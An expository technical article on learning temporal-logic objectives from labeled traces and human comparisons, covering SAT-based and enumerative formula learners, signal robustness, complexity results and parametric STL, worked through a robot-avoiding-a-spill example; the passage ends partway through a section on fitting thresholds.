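# Learning temporal-logic objectives from labeled traces and human comparisons

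## What is a temporal-logic objective, and what does it mean to learn one?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. It adds operators for "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", so that one formula can describe a whole course of events, such as reaching a goal and never entering a spill on the way. A temporal-logic objective is a formula used to judge the behaviour of a robot, a program or any other system that acts step by step. People can write these formulas by hand. Learning an objective means having a computer program infer the formula from behaviours that somebody has labeled good or bad, or from pairs of behaviours for which somebody has said which is better.

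Suppose a robot must reach a goal and avoid a spill on the floor. At each moment, we record whether it is at the goal (g) and whether it is in the spill (s), writing ∅ when neither is true. If the robot arrives at the third moment without touching the spill, the sequence is (∅, ∅, g). If it starts in the spill, leaves it, and then arrives, the sequence is (s, ∅, g). Engineers usually give a robot its objective as a reward, a number it receives at each moment. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, that number depends only on the current state and action. Both runs end in the same state, so the robot receives the same reward for arriving, whether or not it came through the spill.

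A penalty for standing in the spill separates these two runs, but it applies to each moment in the spill, whereas the objective is a condition on the whole run. Under the objective, (∅, ∅, ∅) and (s, ∅, ∅) are both failures. For their rewards to add up to the same total, a moment in the spill must earn the same reward as an empty moment. But then (s, ∅, g) earns as much as (∅, ∅, g), even though the objective distinguishes them. No choice of rewards for the three states can therefore match the objective on both pairs.

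Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, argued that rewards are often given for behaviour that extends over time. They proposed attaching values to temporal-logic formulas, and gave an algorithm that turns the result into an equivalent decision process whose states carry enough history for ordinary methods to work. For the robot, one extra bit, "has touched the spill", is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same remedy for a coffee-making robot, which keeps a variable that records whether an order is waiting, and notes that this remedy is possible except in pathological cases. The hard part is knowing what memory to add. A formula determines this, because a program can compile it into a finite automaton whose state holds the necessary information about the past (*Do It for HER*, 2026).

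### Traces and operators

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the goal". A trace is a finite sequence of moments, each recording which propositions are true then. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes more than one convention for what counts as a moment. An engineer can record a new moment whenever the set of true propositions changes, or at a fixed interval. The change-based convention would shorten (∅, ∅, g) to (∅, g). The robot's traces use a fixed interval, so "next" means one interval later.

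Number the moments of a trace from 0 to the last. The usual reference for temporal logic on finite traces is De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Their definitions fix when a formula holds at moment i:

- X φ ("next φ") holds if the trace has a moment i + 1 and φ holds there. At the last moment X φ is false, whatever φ is.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds at some moment from i to the last, i itself included.
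- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ holds at every moment from i to the last.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds at some moment j, with j no earlier than i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. X and U are the only temporal operators needed, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

"Reach the goal and never enter the spill" becomes F g ∧ G ¬s. We can evaluate it on the trace (s, ∅, g) by finding the value of each subformula at each moment, from the smallest subformula to the largest. The last two rows of the table add formulas that illustrate edge cases.

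| Formula | Moment 0 (s) | Moment 1 (∅) | Moment 2 (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | false | false | true |
| F g | true | true | true |
| ¬s | false | true | true |
| G ¬s | false | true | true |
| F g ∧ G ¬s | **false** | true | true |
| X g | false | true | false |
| ¬g U s | true | false | false |

F g is true at moment 0 because the robot reaches the goal at moment 2. G ¬s is false at moment 0 because the robot is in the spill, but it is true from moment 1 on because the spill is in the past. The conjunction is therefore false at moment 0, so the trace violates the objective even though it ends at the goal. X g is false at moment 2, even though g holds then, because there is no next moment. ¬g U s, "no goal until a spill", is true at moment 0 because s already holds, so ¬g doesn't have to hold at any moment.

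Whether a formula is true can depend on where the trace ends. F g is false on (∅, ∅, ∅) even if the robot would have arrived one tick after the recording stopped. Nested operators can also change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and Tumova and colleagues use it for a robot that must visit the kitchen repeatedly. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, G F φ and F G φ are both true exactly when φ holds at the last moment. G F g is therefore true on (∅, ∅, g) and false on (∅, g, ∅), so it requires the robot to end at g rather than to keep returning there.

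### From propositions to measurements

The logic of the previous paragraphs is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. It shares its syntax with LTL, whose formulas apply to infinite traces and so fit programs that should never terminate. Signal temporal logic, STL, applies to signals, sequences of real-valued measurements over time such as position and speed. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it by adding numerical predicates to a logic that already had time intervals. In place of a proposition STL has a threshold, h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the measurement at time t and h is some real-valued function of it. The grammar is

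φ ::= h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_I φ

where I is a time interval, counted from the moment of evaluation, within which the right-hand side of U must come true. F_I and G_I follow as before. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design in a later paper: the absolute value of x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Neither the 6 nor the 600 has a place in the syntax of LTL.

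Once there are numbers, a yes-or-no answer throws information away. A reading just over a limit and a reading far over it both count as violations. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, a 2010 paper building on Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore give every formula a number at every moment, its robustness ρ. The rules follow the shape of the formula:

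- ρ(h ≥ 0, t) = h(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(G_I φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I
- ρ(F_I φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I
- ρ(φ U_I ψ, t) = the maximum, over t′ in t + I, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′

"And" takes the minimum score over its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over time, because all parts or all moments must satisfy the requirement. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, because one part or one moment is enough.

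Suppose the robot now reports two distances in metres, x to the goal and y to the edge of the spill. It is at the goal when x ≤ 0.5 and clear of the spill when y ≥ 0.2. Over the interval I from moment 0 to moment 2, the objective is F_I (x ≤ 0.5) ∧ G_I (y ≥ 0.2), and three readings are enough to evaluate it.

| | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| goal margin, 0.5 − x | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
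| y | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| spill margin, y − 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The "eventually" part takes the largest goal margin, 0.3. The "always" part takes the smallest spill margin, 0.1. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.1. If the robot had passed 0.05 metres from the spill at moment 1, the spill margin there and the robustness of the whole signal would both have been −0.15.

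A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of zero doesn't determine which. For example, when x = 0 the formula x ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness 0. Donzé and Maler show that if a signal has robustness r, the formula keeps its truth value under any disturbance that shifts every margin by less than |r| at every moment, so the robot in the table can tolerate errors of just under ten centimetres in each distance.

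That 0.1 came from a single reading. Driving the robot to the exact centre of the goal would raise the goal margin but leave the score unchanged. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives an example about timing. A signal that rises above zero at the second of six moments has the same robustness for "above zero at some time" as one that does so only at the sixth, although most people who set a deadline would prefer the earlier one. The paper puts positive weights on subformulas and moments, which changes the size of the robustness but never its sign. Using robustness as a reward also brings back the robot's original difficulty. Robustness depends on the whole signal, so a learning system that receives it as a reward is again outside the standard Markov model, as *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes.

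### Labels, comparisons and the robot's data

The simplest evidence about an objective is a set of traces labeled good or bad. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, call a formula consistent with such a set if it is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. This requirement is stricter than the usual one in machine learning, which allows a few mistakes on the training data.

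The robot's sample has four traces:

| Label | Trace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| good | (∅, ∅, g) | the robot arrives at the last moment |
| good | (∅, g, ∅) | it arrives earlier and moves off again |
| bad | (s, ∅, g) | it starts in the spill, then arrives |
| bad | (∅, ∅, ∅) | it never arrives |

F g is inconsistent with these labels because it is true of the bad trace (s, ∅, g). G ¬s is also inconsistent, because it is true of the other bad trace, in which the robot never enters the spill. The robot doesn't enter the spill after reaching the goal in any of the four traces, so the labels don't show whether that would be acceptable.

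The other kind of evidence is a pairwise comparison, in which a person says that one of two behaviours is better. Both behaviours may be good or both bad, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is acceptable. A person might prefer (∅, g, ∅) to (∅, ∅, g) because the robot gets there sooner. Every consistent formula is true of both traces, so recording that preference takes a number as well as a truth value. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) counts a comparison as respected when the preferred signal has the higher weighted robustness, and looks for the weights that respect as many comparisons as possible. A ranking can be split into comparisons, with ten ranked signals giving 45. Because of the sign property, no positive weights can reproduce a preference for a signal that violates the formula over one that satisfies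 it. This limit is deliberate, because the formula contains the safety requirements. Comparisons can also help identify which of several candidate formulas is the right one.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement. As long as no trace carries both labels, a consistent formula always exists, and Neider and Gavran show how to build one. For each pair of a good trace and a bad trace, they write a small formula describing the first moment at which the two differ. For the good trace (∅, ∅, g) and the bad trace (∅, ∅, ∅), this is X X g. They then join the formulas for each good trace with "and", and join the results for all the good traces with "or". The final formula fits the sample perfectly, but it only lists differences in the data, so there is no reason to trust it on a new trace. Learners therefore usually look for a small formula.

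The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, which places each operator above the parts it joins. A negated proposition counts as one node, as in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). F g ∧ G ¬s therefore has size 5: the ∧, the F, the g, the G and the ¬s. Neider and Gavran instead count distinct subformulas, with ¬s and s as two, so the same formula has size 6. They also count a repeated subformula only once. The formula (p U G q) ∨ X G q has eight nodes as a tree but only six distinct subformulas, because G q appears twice. "The shortest consistent formula" can therefore mean different formulas in different papers.

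### From program specification to robots

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for specifying what a concurrent program should do. It became a foundation of verification, the mathematical checking of a system against its specification. Verification requires the specification to be written as a formula, and engineers found such formulas slow to write and easy to get wrong. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck.

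Specification mining tries to recover a system's specifications from its behaviour. For example, an analyst records runs of an undocumented program, and a tool proposes formulas that fit them. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) places learning LTLf formulas in this tradition and mentions detecting malicious behaviour among its uses. Early tools could find only simple properties or needed the user to supply a template, which is a formula shape with some parts left open. Neider and Gavran presented their 2018 method as the first to learn unrestricted LTL formulas without templates, and tested it on a faulty leader election among servers.

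Research in robotics and control added signals, STL and a new use for the learned formula. A planner can take the formula and produce behaviour that satisfies it. Tumova and colleagues present learning from good and bad behaviour alongside direct ways of obtaining a specification, including structured English, graphical interfaces and translation from natural language by large language models.

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the labels do not settle which formula to learn. A robot moves among regions A, B and R, and R is dangerous. The log holds one good trace, in which the robot starts in A and then stays in B, and one bad trace, in which it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X G B, "start in A, then stay in B for ever", which is consistent with both labels but does not capture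 the developer's concern, which was avoiding R. A preference for short formulas makes matters worse, since the single proposition A, "start in A", already separates the two traces. So does ¬B, which has the same size but disagrees with A about any run that starts in R. If the template is fixed as G ¬p, "never p", and only p is left to learn, the only consistent formula is G ¬R, because G ¬A and G ¬B are false of the good trace.

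The same two traces thus give "start in A" or "never enter R", depending on which template someone chose before looking at them. Learning from comparisons does not remove this dependence. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that two formulas true of exactly the same signals can differ in which rankings their weighted robustness can produce. For any method that learns such objectives, this leaves open how much of the result the template determines, and how a preference for short formulas affects the result when several formulas fit the data equally well.

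## How does a program find a formula that separates good traces from bad?

The list of first differences between good and bad traces gives a program a consistent formula without any search. For the robot's four traces, that formula is

(¬s ∧ X X g) ∨ (¬s ∧ X g)

This formula has size 10 and fits all four labels. But it is false on (∅, ∅, ∅, g), where the robot arrives one moment later than in the data, and on (g, ∅, ∅), where the robot starts at the goal. Apart from the condition on the first moment, the formula requires only that the robot be at the goal at moment 1 or moment 2.

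Neider and Gavran therefore set their program the harder task of finding a consistent formula that is as small as possible, because people have to read the result. The smallest formula may not be the intended one.

### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

A SAT solver takes a formula of propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, and either finds truth values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. Modern solvers can handle millions of variables, so Neider and Gavran translate the learning task into propositional logic. For a chosen size n, the translated formula is satisfiable exactly when some temporal formula with n distinct subformulas is consistent with the sample. The program starts at n = 1 and raises n by one whenever the solver finds no solution. The search must end, because the long formula above is consistent with the sample and n never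 has to exceed its size.

The unknown formula is a diagram of n numbered nodes. Every operator has a higher number than the parts it joins, and node n stands for the whole formula. The solver's variables describe the diagram and its behaviour on the data:

- a label variable for each node and each symbol, true when the node carries that proposition or operator;
- child variables, true when node j is the left (or right) part of node i;
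- truth variables y(i, t) for each trace, true when the subformula at node i holds at moment t of that trace.

Constraints tie these variables together. Each node carries exactly one label, and node 1 is always a proposition, since nothing lies below it. If node i carries ¬ and its part is node j, then i is true at a moment exactly when j is false there. If node i carries U, with node j on the left and node k on the right, the constraint at moment t is

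y(i, t) ↔ for some t′ ≥ t, y(k, t′) holds, and y(j, t″) holds for every t″ with t ≤ t″ < t′

which copies the definition of "until". The labels enter last: node n must be true at moment 0 of every good trace and false at moment 0 of every bad one. Any solution the solver finds spells out a consistent formula, which the program reads off from the label and child variables.

Neider and Gavran wrote the constraints for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, so the last recorded moment is followed by the start of the loop. On a finite trace, X is false at the last moment and U depends only on moments up to the end. The rest of the encoding stays the same.

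### The robot's shortest formula

For the robot, the solver reports no solution at n = 1, 2 and 3. At n = 4 it can return s as node 1, g as node 2, ¬s as node 3 and ¬s U g as node 4. The truth variables then have these values, with one digit for each moment:

| Trace | Label | ¬s | g | ¬s U g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (∅, ∅, g) | good | 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 | **1** 1 1 |
| (∅, g, ∅) | good | 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 | **1** 1 0 |
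| (s, ∅, g) | bad | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | **0** 1 1 |
| (∅, ∅, ∅) | bad | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | **0** 0 0 |

The digits in bold match the labels. The solver could also return (s → g) U g, which has four distinct subformulas too and is true of exactly the same traces.

If a negated proposition counts as one node, ¬s U g has size 3, and no smaller formula separates the good traces from the bad. A formula containing only g fails because g has the same value at every moment in the good trace (∅, ∅, g) and the bad trace (s, ∅, g). A formula containing only s fails because s is false at every moment in both the good trace (∅, ∅, g) and the bad trace (∅, ∅, ∅). A consistent formula must therefore contain both propositions and an operator to join them, which takes at least three nodes.

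The same kind of reasoning works for size 3. Joining two propositions with ∧ or ∨ tests only moment 0, where (∅, ∅, g) and (∅, ∅, ∅) are identical, so the operator has to be U. The right-hand side cannot be ¬s or ¬g, because both hold at moment 0 of the bad trace (∅, ∅, ∅), or s, because s never holds in a good trace, so it must be g. The left-hand side must hold at moment 0 of the good traces, which rules out s. The only consistent formula of size 3 is therefore ¬s U g, "stay out of the spill until you reach the goal". It differs from F g ∧ G ¬s, which has size 5, only on runs where the robot is in the spill when it first reaches the goal or later.

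The encoding also lets a user restrict the formula to a template by adding constraints on the label and child variables. After the solver finds one consistent formula, the program can run the solver again to find a different one.

### Learning small pieces and joining them

The translated formula grows with the cube of n and the cube of each trace's length. Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples that they generated from common specification patterns. Each trace stored ten moments, and the samples ranged from 50 to 5,000 moments in total length. The SAT learner frequently ran out of time on samples longer than about 2,000 moments.

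Their second method runs the SAT learner only on small subsets of the sample. Each run returns a short formula that separates a few good traces from a few bad ones. The runs continue until every pair of a good and a bad trace has a short formula that is true of the good one and false of the bad one. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree that uses the short formulas as yes-or-no questions and classifies every trace correctly. The tree can be written as a single temporal formula by joining the answers along each path that ends in "good" with "and", then joining those paths with "or".

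For the robot, comparing the two good traces with (s, ∅, g) gives ¬s, and comparing them with (∅, ∅, ∅) gives F g. The tree that tests both formulas represents ¬s ∧ F g. This formula is consistent, but it is one node longer than ¬s U g and only forbids starting in the spill. Unlike ¬s U g, it accepts (∅, s, g), where the robot walks through the spill on its way.

With subsets of three traces, this method finished on all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the SAT learner's. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large.

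### Generating formulas from the smallest up

A program can also generate formulas directly, smallest first, without a solver. To make the formulas of size k + 1, it applies each one-place operator to every formula of size k and joins every pair of formulas whose sizes add up to k. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* describes a fast version that Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published in 2024. Their program stores each formula as a table with one bit for each moment of each trace, like the columns in the robot's table. It computes a new table from old ones in a few machine operations. For X, for example, it shifts every row one place to the left.

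The program also discards duplicates. If two formulas have the same table, either can replace the other inside any larger formula without changing the result on this sample, so the program needs only one. The robot's search starts from s, g, ¬s and ¬g, which gives 16 formulas of size 1 or 2. Three of these are duplicates, since F s has the same table as s, G s the same as X s, and G ¬s the same as ¬s.

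The program drops G ¬s ("never in the spill from now on") as a duplicate of ¬s ("not in the spill now"). The only spill in the data comes at the start of a trace, so the two formulas agree at all twelve recorded moments. The program therefore never builds F g ∧ G ¬s, which is how the designer would state the objective. It still finds a smallest consistent formula, because ¬s can replace G ¬s in any formula without changing its value on this data.

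Even with duplicates removed, the number of candidates eventually becomes too large to search. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, give a formula for the number of candidates. With two letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, that number grows roughly sevenfold with each added node. Every table also takes up memory, and duplicates become rarer as the traces get longer or more numerous. In practice, exhaustive search does not get much beyond size 8.

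Valizadeh and colleagues ran their search on graphics processors, which perform the same operation on many tables at once. If the search runs out of memory, the program splits the good traces into two halves, finds a formula that separates each half from all the bad traces, and joins the two formulas with "or". It can also split the bad traces and join the resulting formulas with "and".

### Searching a fragment first

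The tool Scarlet, introduced in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021), reduces the number of formulas it must generate by starting with directed formulas, which use X, F and ∧ to list conditions in the order they must come true. For example, F(p ∧ F q) is directed. F p ∧ F q leaves the order open, so it is not directed, but it is equivalent to a disjunction of two directed formulas, F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p). Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to a Boolean combination of directed formulas. A mirror-image family covers formulas that use G in place of F.

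Scarlet generates these formulas in order of size and combines them using either a decision tree or a greedy search. In Raha and colleagues' running example, a robot must visit an office (o) and then a rubbish container (c). One bad trace visits them in the wrong order, and two others cross a wet area (w). F(o ∧ F X c) excludes the first bad trace, G ¬w excludes the other two, and their conjunction separates the sample. Scarlet outputs a formula as soon as it finds one and then keeps looking for smaller ones, so a user who stops it early usually still has an answer.

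Scarlet does not use the "until" operator, U. Without it, the shortest formula consistent with the spill robot's four traces is ¬s ∧ F g, of size 4, which accepts a walk through the spill. Leaving out one operator is enough to change which behaviour counts as good, even with the same traces and the same preference for short formulas.

### Combining formulas as sets

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* introduces Bolt, a tool that keeps "until" but stops the exhaustive search at formulas of size 8. If none of these formulas is consistent, Bolt uses them as building blocks and combines them only with ∧ and ∨. At this stage, only each block's value at moment 0 matters, because whether a trace satisfies a Boolean combination depends only on which of the blocks it satisfies. Each block can then be stored as one bit per trace instead of a table, and many blocks that used to differ become identical.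 Over 780 test tasks, this reduced the number of blocks by a factor of 3.5 on average.

Each block stands for the set of traces that satisfy it. The program must then combine these sets, using unions and intersections, into exactly the set of good traces, at the smallest total size. This is possible if and only if, for every pair of a good and a bad trace, some block is true of the good one and false of the bad one.

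Bolt first discards a block if another is no larger and classifies at least the same traces correctly. It then builds combinations of the remaining blocks in order of size and keeps only the 100 at each size that classify the most traces correctly. If no combination up to size 70 separates the good traces from the bad, Bolt splits the good or the bad traces in half and solves the parts separately. Splitting always leads to a formula that classifies every trace correctly if the blocks allow one. Because Bolt keeps only 100 candidates at each size, it can miss a shorter formula.

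### How the tools compare

The Bolt paper also assembles a benchmark of 15,595 learning tasks in ten families. In each task, a script picks a formula and generates good and bad traces from it, with 16, 32 or 64 moments per trace and usually 5, 20 or 100 traces of each kind. Each tool had 60 seconds per task. The size ratio in the table is the size of the returned formula divided by the size of the shortest formula any tool found for that task.

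| Tool | Tasks | Solved | Average time | Average size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 15,595 | 11,468 | 4.21 s | 1.15 |
| Bolt | 15,595 | 14,374 | 2.05 s | 1.01 |
| Graphics-processor search | 11,038 | 10,948 | 2.48 s | 1.09 |
| Bolt, on the same 11,038 tasks | 11,038 | 10,259 | 2.56 s | 1.02 |

Bolt solved 2,906 more tasks than Scarlet. It was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the benchmark, and in 98% of cases its formula was no longer than Scarlet's. Their average times differ by only a factor of two because each average covers only the tasks that tool solved, so Bolt's includes many hard tasks that Scarlet did not finish.

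Results for individual task families show how much the choice of operators matters. On tasks generated from nested "until" formulas of the form a U (b U (c …)), Bolt solved all 2,160. Scarlet, which has to express "until" by other means, solved 1,188, with formulas 1.70 times as long as the shortest known. Formulas of the form F a ∧ F b ∧ F c … suit Scarlet's fragment, and on tasks generated from them Scarlet solved 1,304 of 1,800 and Bolt 1,082. Scarlet did worst on the family in which a single good trace has to be separated from many bad traces that differ from it in a few bits. It solved 3 of these 500 tasks, and Bolt solved 304.

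The graphics-processor program could not handle traces of 64 moments or more, so the comparison leaves out 4,557 tasks. It solved more of the remaining tasks than Bolt in about the same average time, but it used far more parallel hardware. We can learn little from its size ratio because it uses a smaller set of operators.

The benchmark counts a task as solved when the returned formula is consistent with the labeled traces. These figures therefore measure speed and formula length, not how often a tool recovered the formula that generated the traces.

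### Why a guarantee of the shortest formula is expensive

The SAT learner and plain enumeration guarantee a smallest formula if they finish. The decision-tree method and Bolt give up that guarantee to run faster. Complexity theory explains why a program cannot easily have both the guarantee and the speed. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe none exists.

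As a yes-or-no question, the learning problem is whether some formula of size at most k is consistent with a given sample. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved the first hardness results, for three sets of operators. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) extended these results to all 32 subsets of {F, G, X, ∧, ∨} in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*. Their formulas contain no negation or "until", and their traces are finite, with exactly one proposition true at each moment.

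| Operators allowed | Finding a smallest formula |
|---|---|
| only F, G and X, or only ∧ and ∨, or just G and ∧ | polynomial |
| just F and ∨ | polynomial for a fixed set of letters, NP-complete if the set is part of the input |
| any set containing X and ∧, X and ∨, F and ∧, or G and ∨ | NP-complete |

The search is easy in some cases because the formulas can express only a few kinds of property. With only F, G and X, every formula that some trace satisfies reduces to one of four shapes, X…X a, X…X F a, X…X G a or X…X F G a, and a program can try all the formulas of these shapes.

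For the hard cases, Mascle and colleagues show that a fast learning algorithm would also solve an NP-complete problem quickly. They use set cover and the related hitting set problem, where the task is to choose at most k numbers so that each given set contains at least one of them. For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the number 2 alone is enough.

Their simplest proof applies to sets of operators that include F and ∨. It turns each given set into a good trace, where position i carries the letter aᵢ if i belongs to the set and a neutral letter b otherwise. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} become (a₁, a₂, b) and (b, a₂, a₃), and the only bad trace is (b, b, b). The hitting set {2} becomes the formula F a₂. In general, a hitting set of k numbers gives a consistent formula of size 2k, which is F followed by a disjunction of k letters.

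The converse also holds. A formula of size 2k contains at most k letters. If it contains no letter from one of the sets and is true of that set's trace, it is also true of (b, b, b). The letters of a consistent formula therefore form a hitting set, so a fast algorithm for finding the shortest formula would also solve hitting set quickly.

A formula that is only nearly the shortest can be easier to find. With X and ∧, a formula can only state which letters appear at certain positions. If the last of these positions is p, the formula can be written with a size between p and 3p − 2. A program can find the smallest p that allows separation and state every letter the good traces share up to position p, which gives a formula at most three times the minimum size. Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm with this factor of three, correcting Fijalkow and Lagarde's claim that no polynomial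 algorithm could do better than a factor of about log n for n traces. That limit does hold for F and ∧ when the set of letters is part of the input.

These are worst-case results. The simple enumeration that Mascle and colleagues analyse takes time exponential in the size of the formula but only linear in the number and length of the traces, so an exact search can stay practical on a large sample if the shortest consistent formula is small.

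### Until

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved that learning is NP-hard for full LTL, including "until", on infinite traces where several propositions can be true at once. They reduce propositional satisfiability to learning. Each variable x of a propositional formula becomes two propositions, x for "x is true" and x̄ for "x is false". Each clause becomes a good trace in which the propositions for its literals hold forever. Each variable also adds a good trace in which both x and x̄ hold forever. The only bad trace is one in which no proposition ever holds.

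The paper's example is x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃). The traces for its three clauses repeat {x₁}, {x̄₁, x₂, x̄₃} and {x̄₂, x₃}, respectively. The size limit for m variables is 2m − 1, which is 5 here, enough for one proposition per variable and the operators that join them. Temporal operators don't help because no trace changes over time. Making all three variables true satisfies the original formula, and correspondingly x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ separates the traces.

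The converse is harder to prove because a formula that separates the traces need not be a plain disjunction. For example, (x₁ ⇔ x₂) ⇒ x₃ also has size 5 and separates them. Bordais and colleagues prove that if any formula within the size limit separates the traces, the original formula has a satisfying assignment.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) found in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that the difficulty comes from the two-place operators. Without a limit on how often they occur, learning LTL is NP-complete whichever of them the language contains. If their number is fixed in advance, an algorithm needs only logarithmic memory, and therefore only polynomial time. The formulas ¬s U g and F g ∧ G ¬s each contain just one. A designer can thus get a fast exact search by capping the number of two-place operators, and this cap is a mild kind of template.

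For finite traces, Mascle and colleagues leave open whether learning formulas with "until" is NP-complete in their setting. They say it is unclear whether a consistent formula of polynomial size always exists there.

### Deadlines

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) adds whole-number time limits to the operators, so F with the interval [0, 5] means "within 5 time units". Its traces record the delay before each event, so two traces can contain the same events in the same order and differ only in timing. No LTL formula separates such a pair. In *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) give the example of a scheduler where a task finishes 3.5 time units after its release in the good trace and 12.5 in the bad one.

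Their program looks for pairs of traces like these and finds two events whose distance in time is below some whole number in one trace and above it in the other. It writes a small timed formula using that number and adds the formula to the traces as a new proposition. Once the propositions alone distinguish every good trace from every bad one, the program removes the delays and passes the traces to an ordinary LTL learner.

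In one example, each trace starts with an event without p, followed by three events with p. In the good trace, the delays before those three events are 1.5, 2.6 and 1.5. One bad trace shortens the first delay to 1.2, and another shortens the last to 1.2. Any two neighbouring delays in the good trace add up to 4.1, while each bad trace has a pair that adds up to 3.8. The program therefore uses 4, which lies between these sums. It defines φ₁ as "an event without p occurred within the last 4 time units" and φ₂ as "φ₁ held within the last 4 time units". With these as extra propositions, Bolt returns F ¬φ₂, which is true only of the good trace.

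Ho and colleagues prove that their method can produce a separating formula, though not necessarily the shortest, whenever a timed automaton (a finite-state machine with clocks) could separate the two sets of traces. To guarantee this, they extend MITL with operators that refer to the past and operators that require several events to occur in order within one interval. Finding the conflicting pairs can take time exponential in the number of propositions, because the program compares the traces under one subset of the propositions after another.

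## How are formulas learned for real-valued signals?

The robot's objective for measured distances, F_I (x ≤ 0.5) ∧ G_I (y ≥ 0.2), contains two thresholds and a time interval. A program that learns from labeled signals has to find these numbers along with the operators. Most such programs minimise the misclassification rate, the share of signals on which the formula and the label disagree, rather than requiring a formula that agrees with every label.

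### Fitting numbers to a fixed shape

Learning a formula is easiest when someone has already fixed its structure and only the numbers need to be learned. Parametric STL is a notation for such formulas. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines it as STL with parameters in place of thresholds and interval endpoints. For example, G_[0,b] (v ≤ c) means "the speed stays at or below c until time b", and its parameters are b and c.

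Raising c can make this formula true of a signal but never false, because a speed below one limit is also below any higher limit. Raising b can only make it false, because the limit must then hold at more moments. A formula is monotone in a parameter if raising the parameter can change its truth value in only one direction. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) ensures monotonicity by letting each parameter appear only once. A formula may not be monotone in a parameter that appears twice. For example, a robot moving at a steady 0.8 metres per second violates G_I (c ≤ v ≤ c + 0.5) at c = 0.2, satisfies it at c = 0.5 and violates it again at c = 1.

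If a formula is monotone in a parameter c, its truth value on each signal changes at one boundary value of c, which bisection finds. Suppose the robot must obey an unknown speed limit c between 0 and 2 metres per second, expressed as G_I (v ≤ c), and three signals are available.

| Label | Speeds | Boundary after five tests |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 | between 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| good | 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | between 0.875 and 0.9375 |
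| bad | 0.5, 1.4, 0.7 | between 1.375 and 1.4375 |

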